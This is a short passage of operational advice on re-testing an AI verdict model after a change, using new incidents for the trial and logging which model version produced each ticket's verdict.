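A small repeat trial is worthwhile if the new model makes different kinds of wrong verdicts or words its messages differently. The trial needs new incidents, because engineers will remember the old ones from the debriefing. A supplier may also update a model when the company has changed nothing, so every ticket should record which version produced the verdict.
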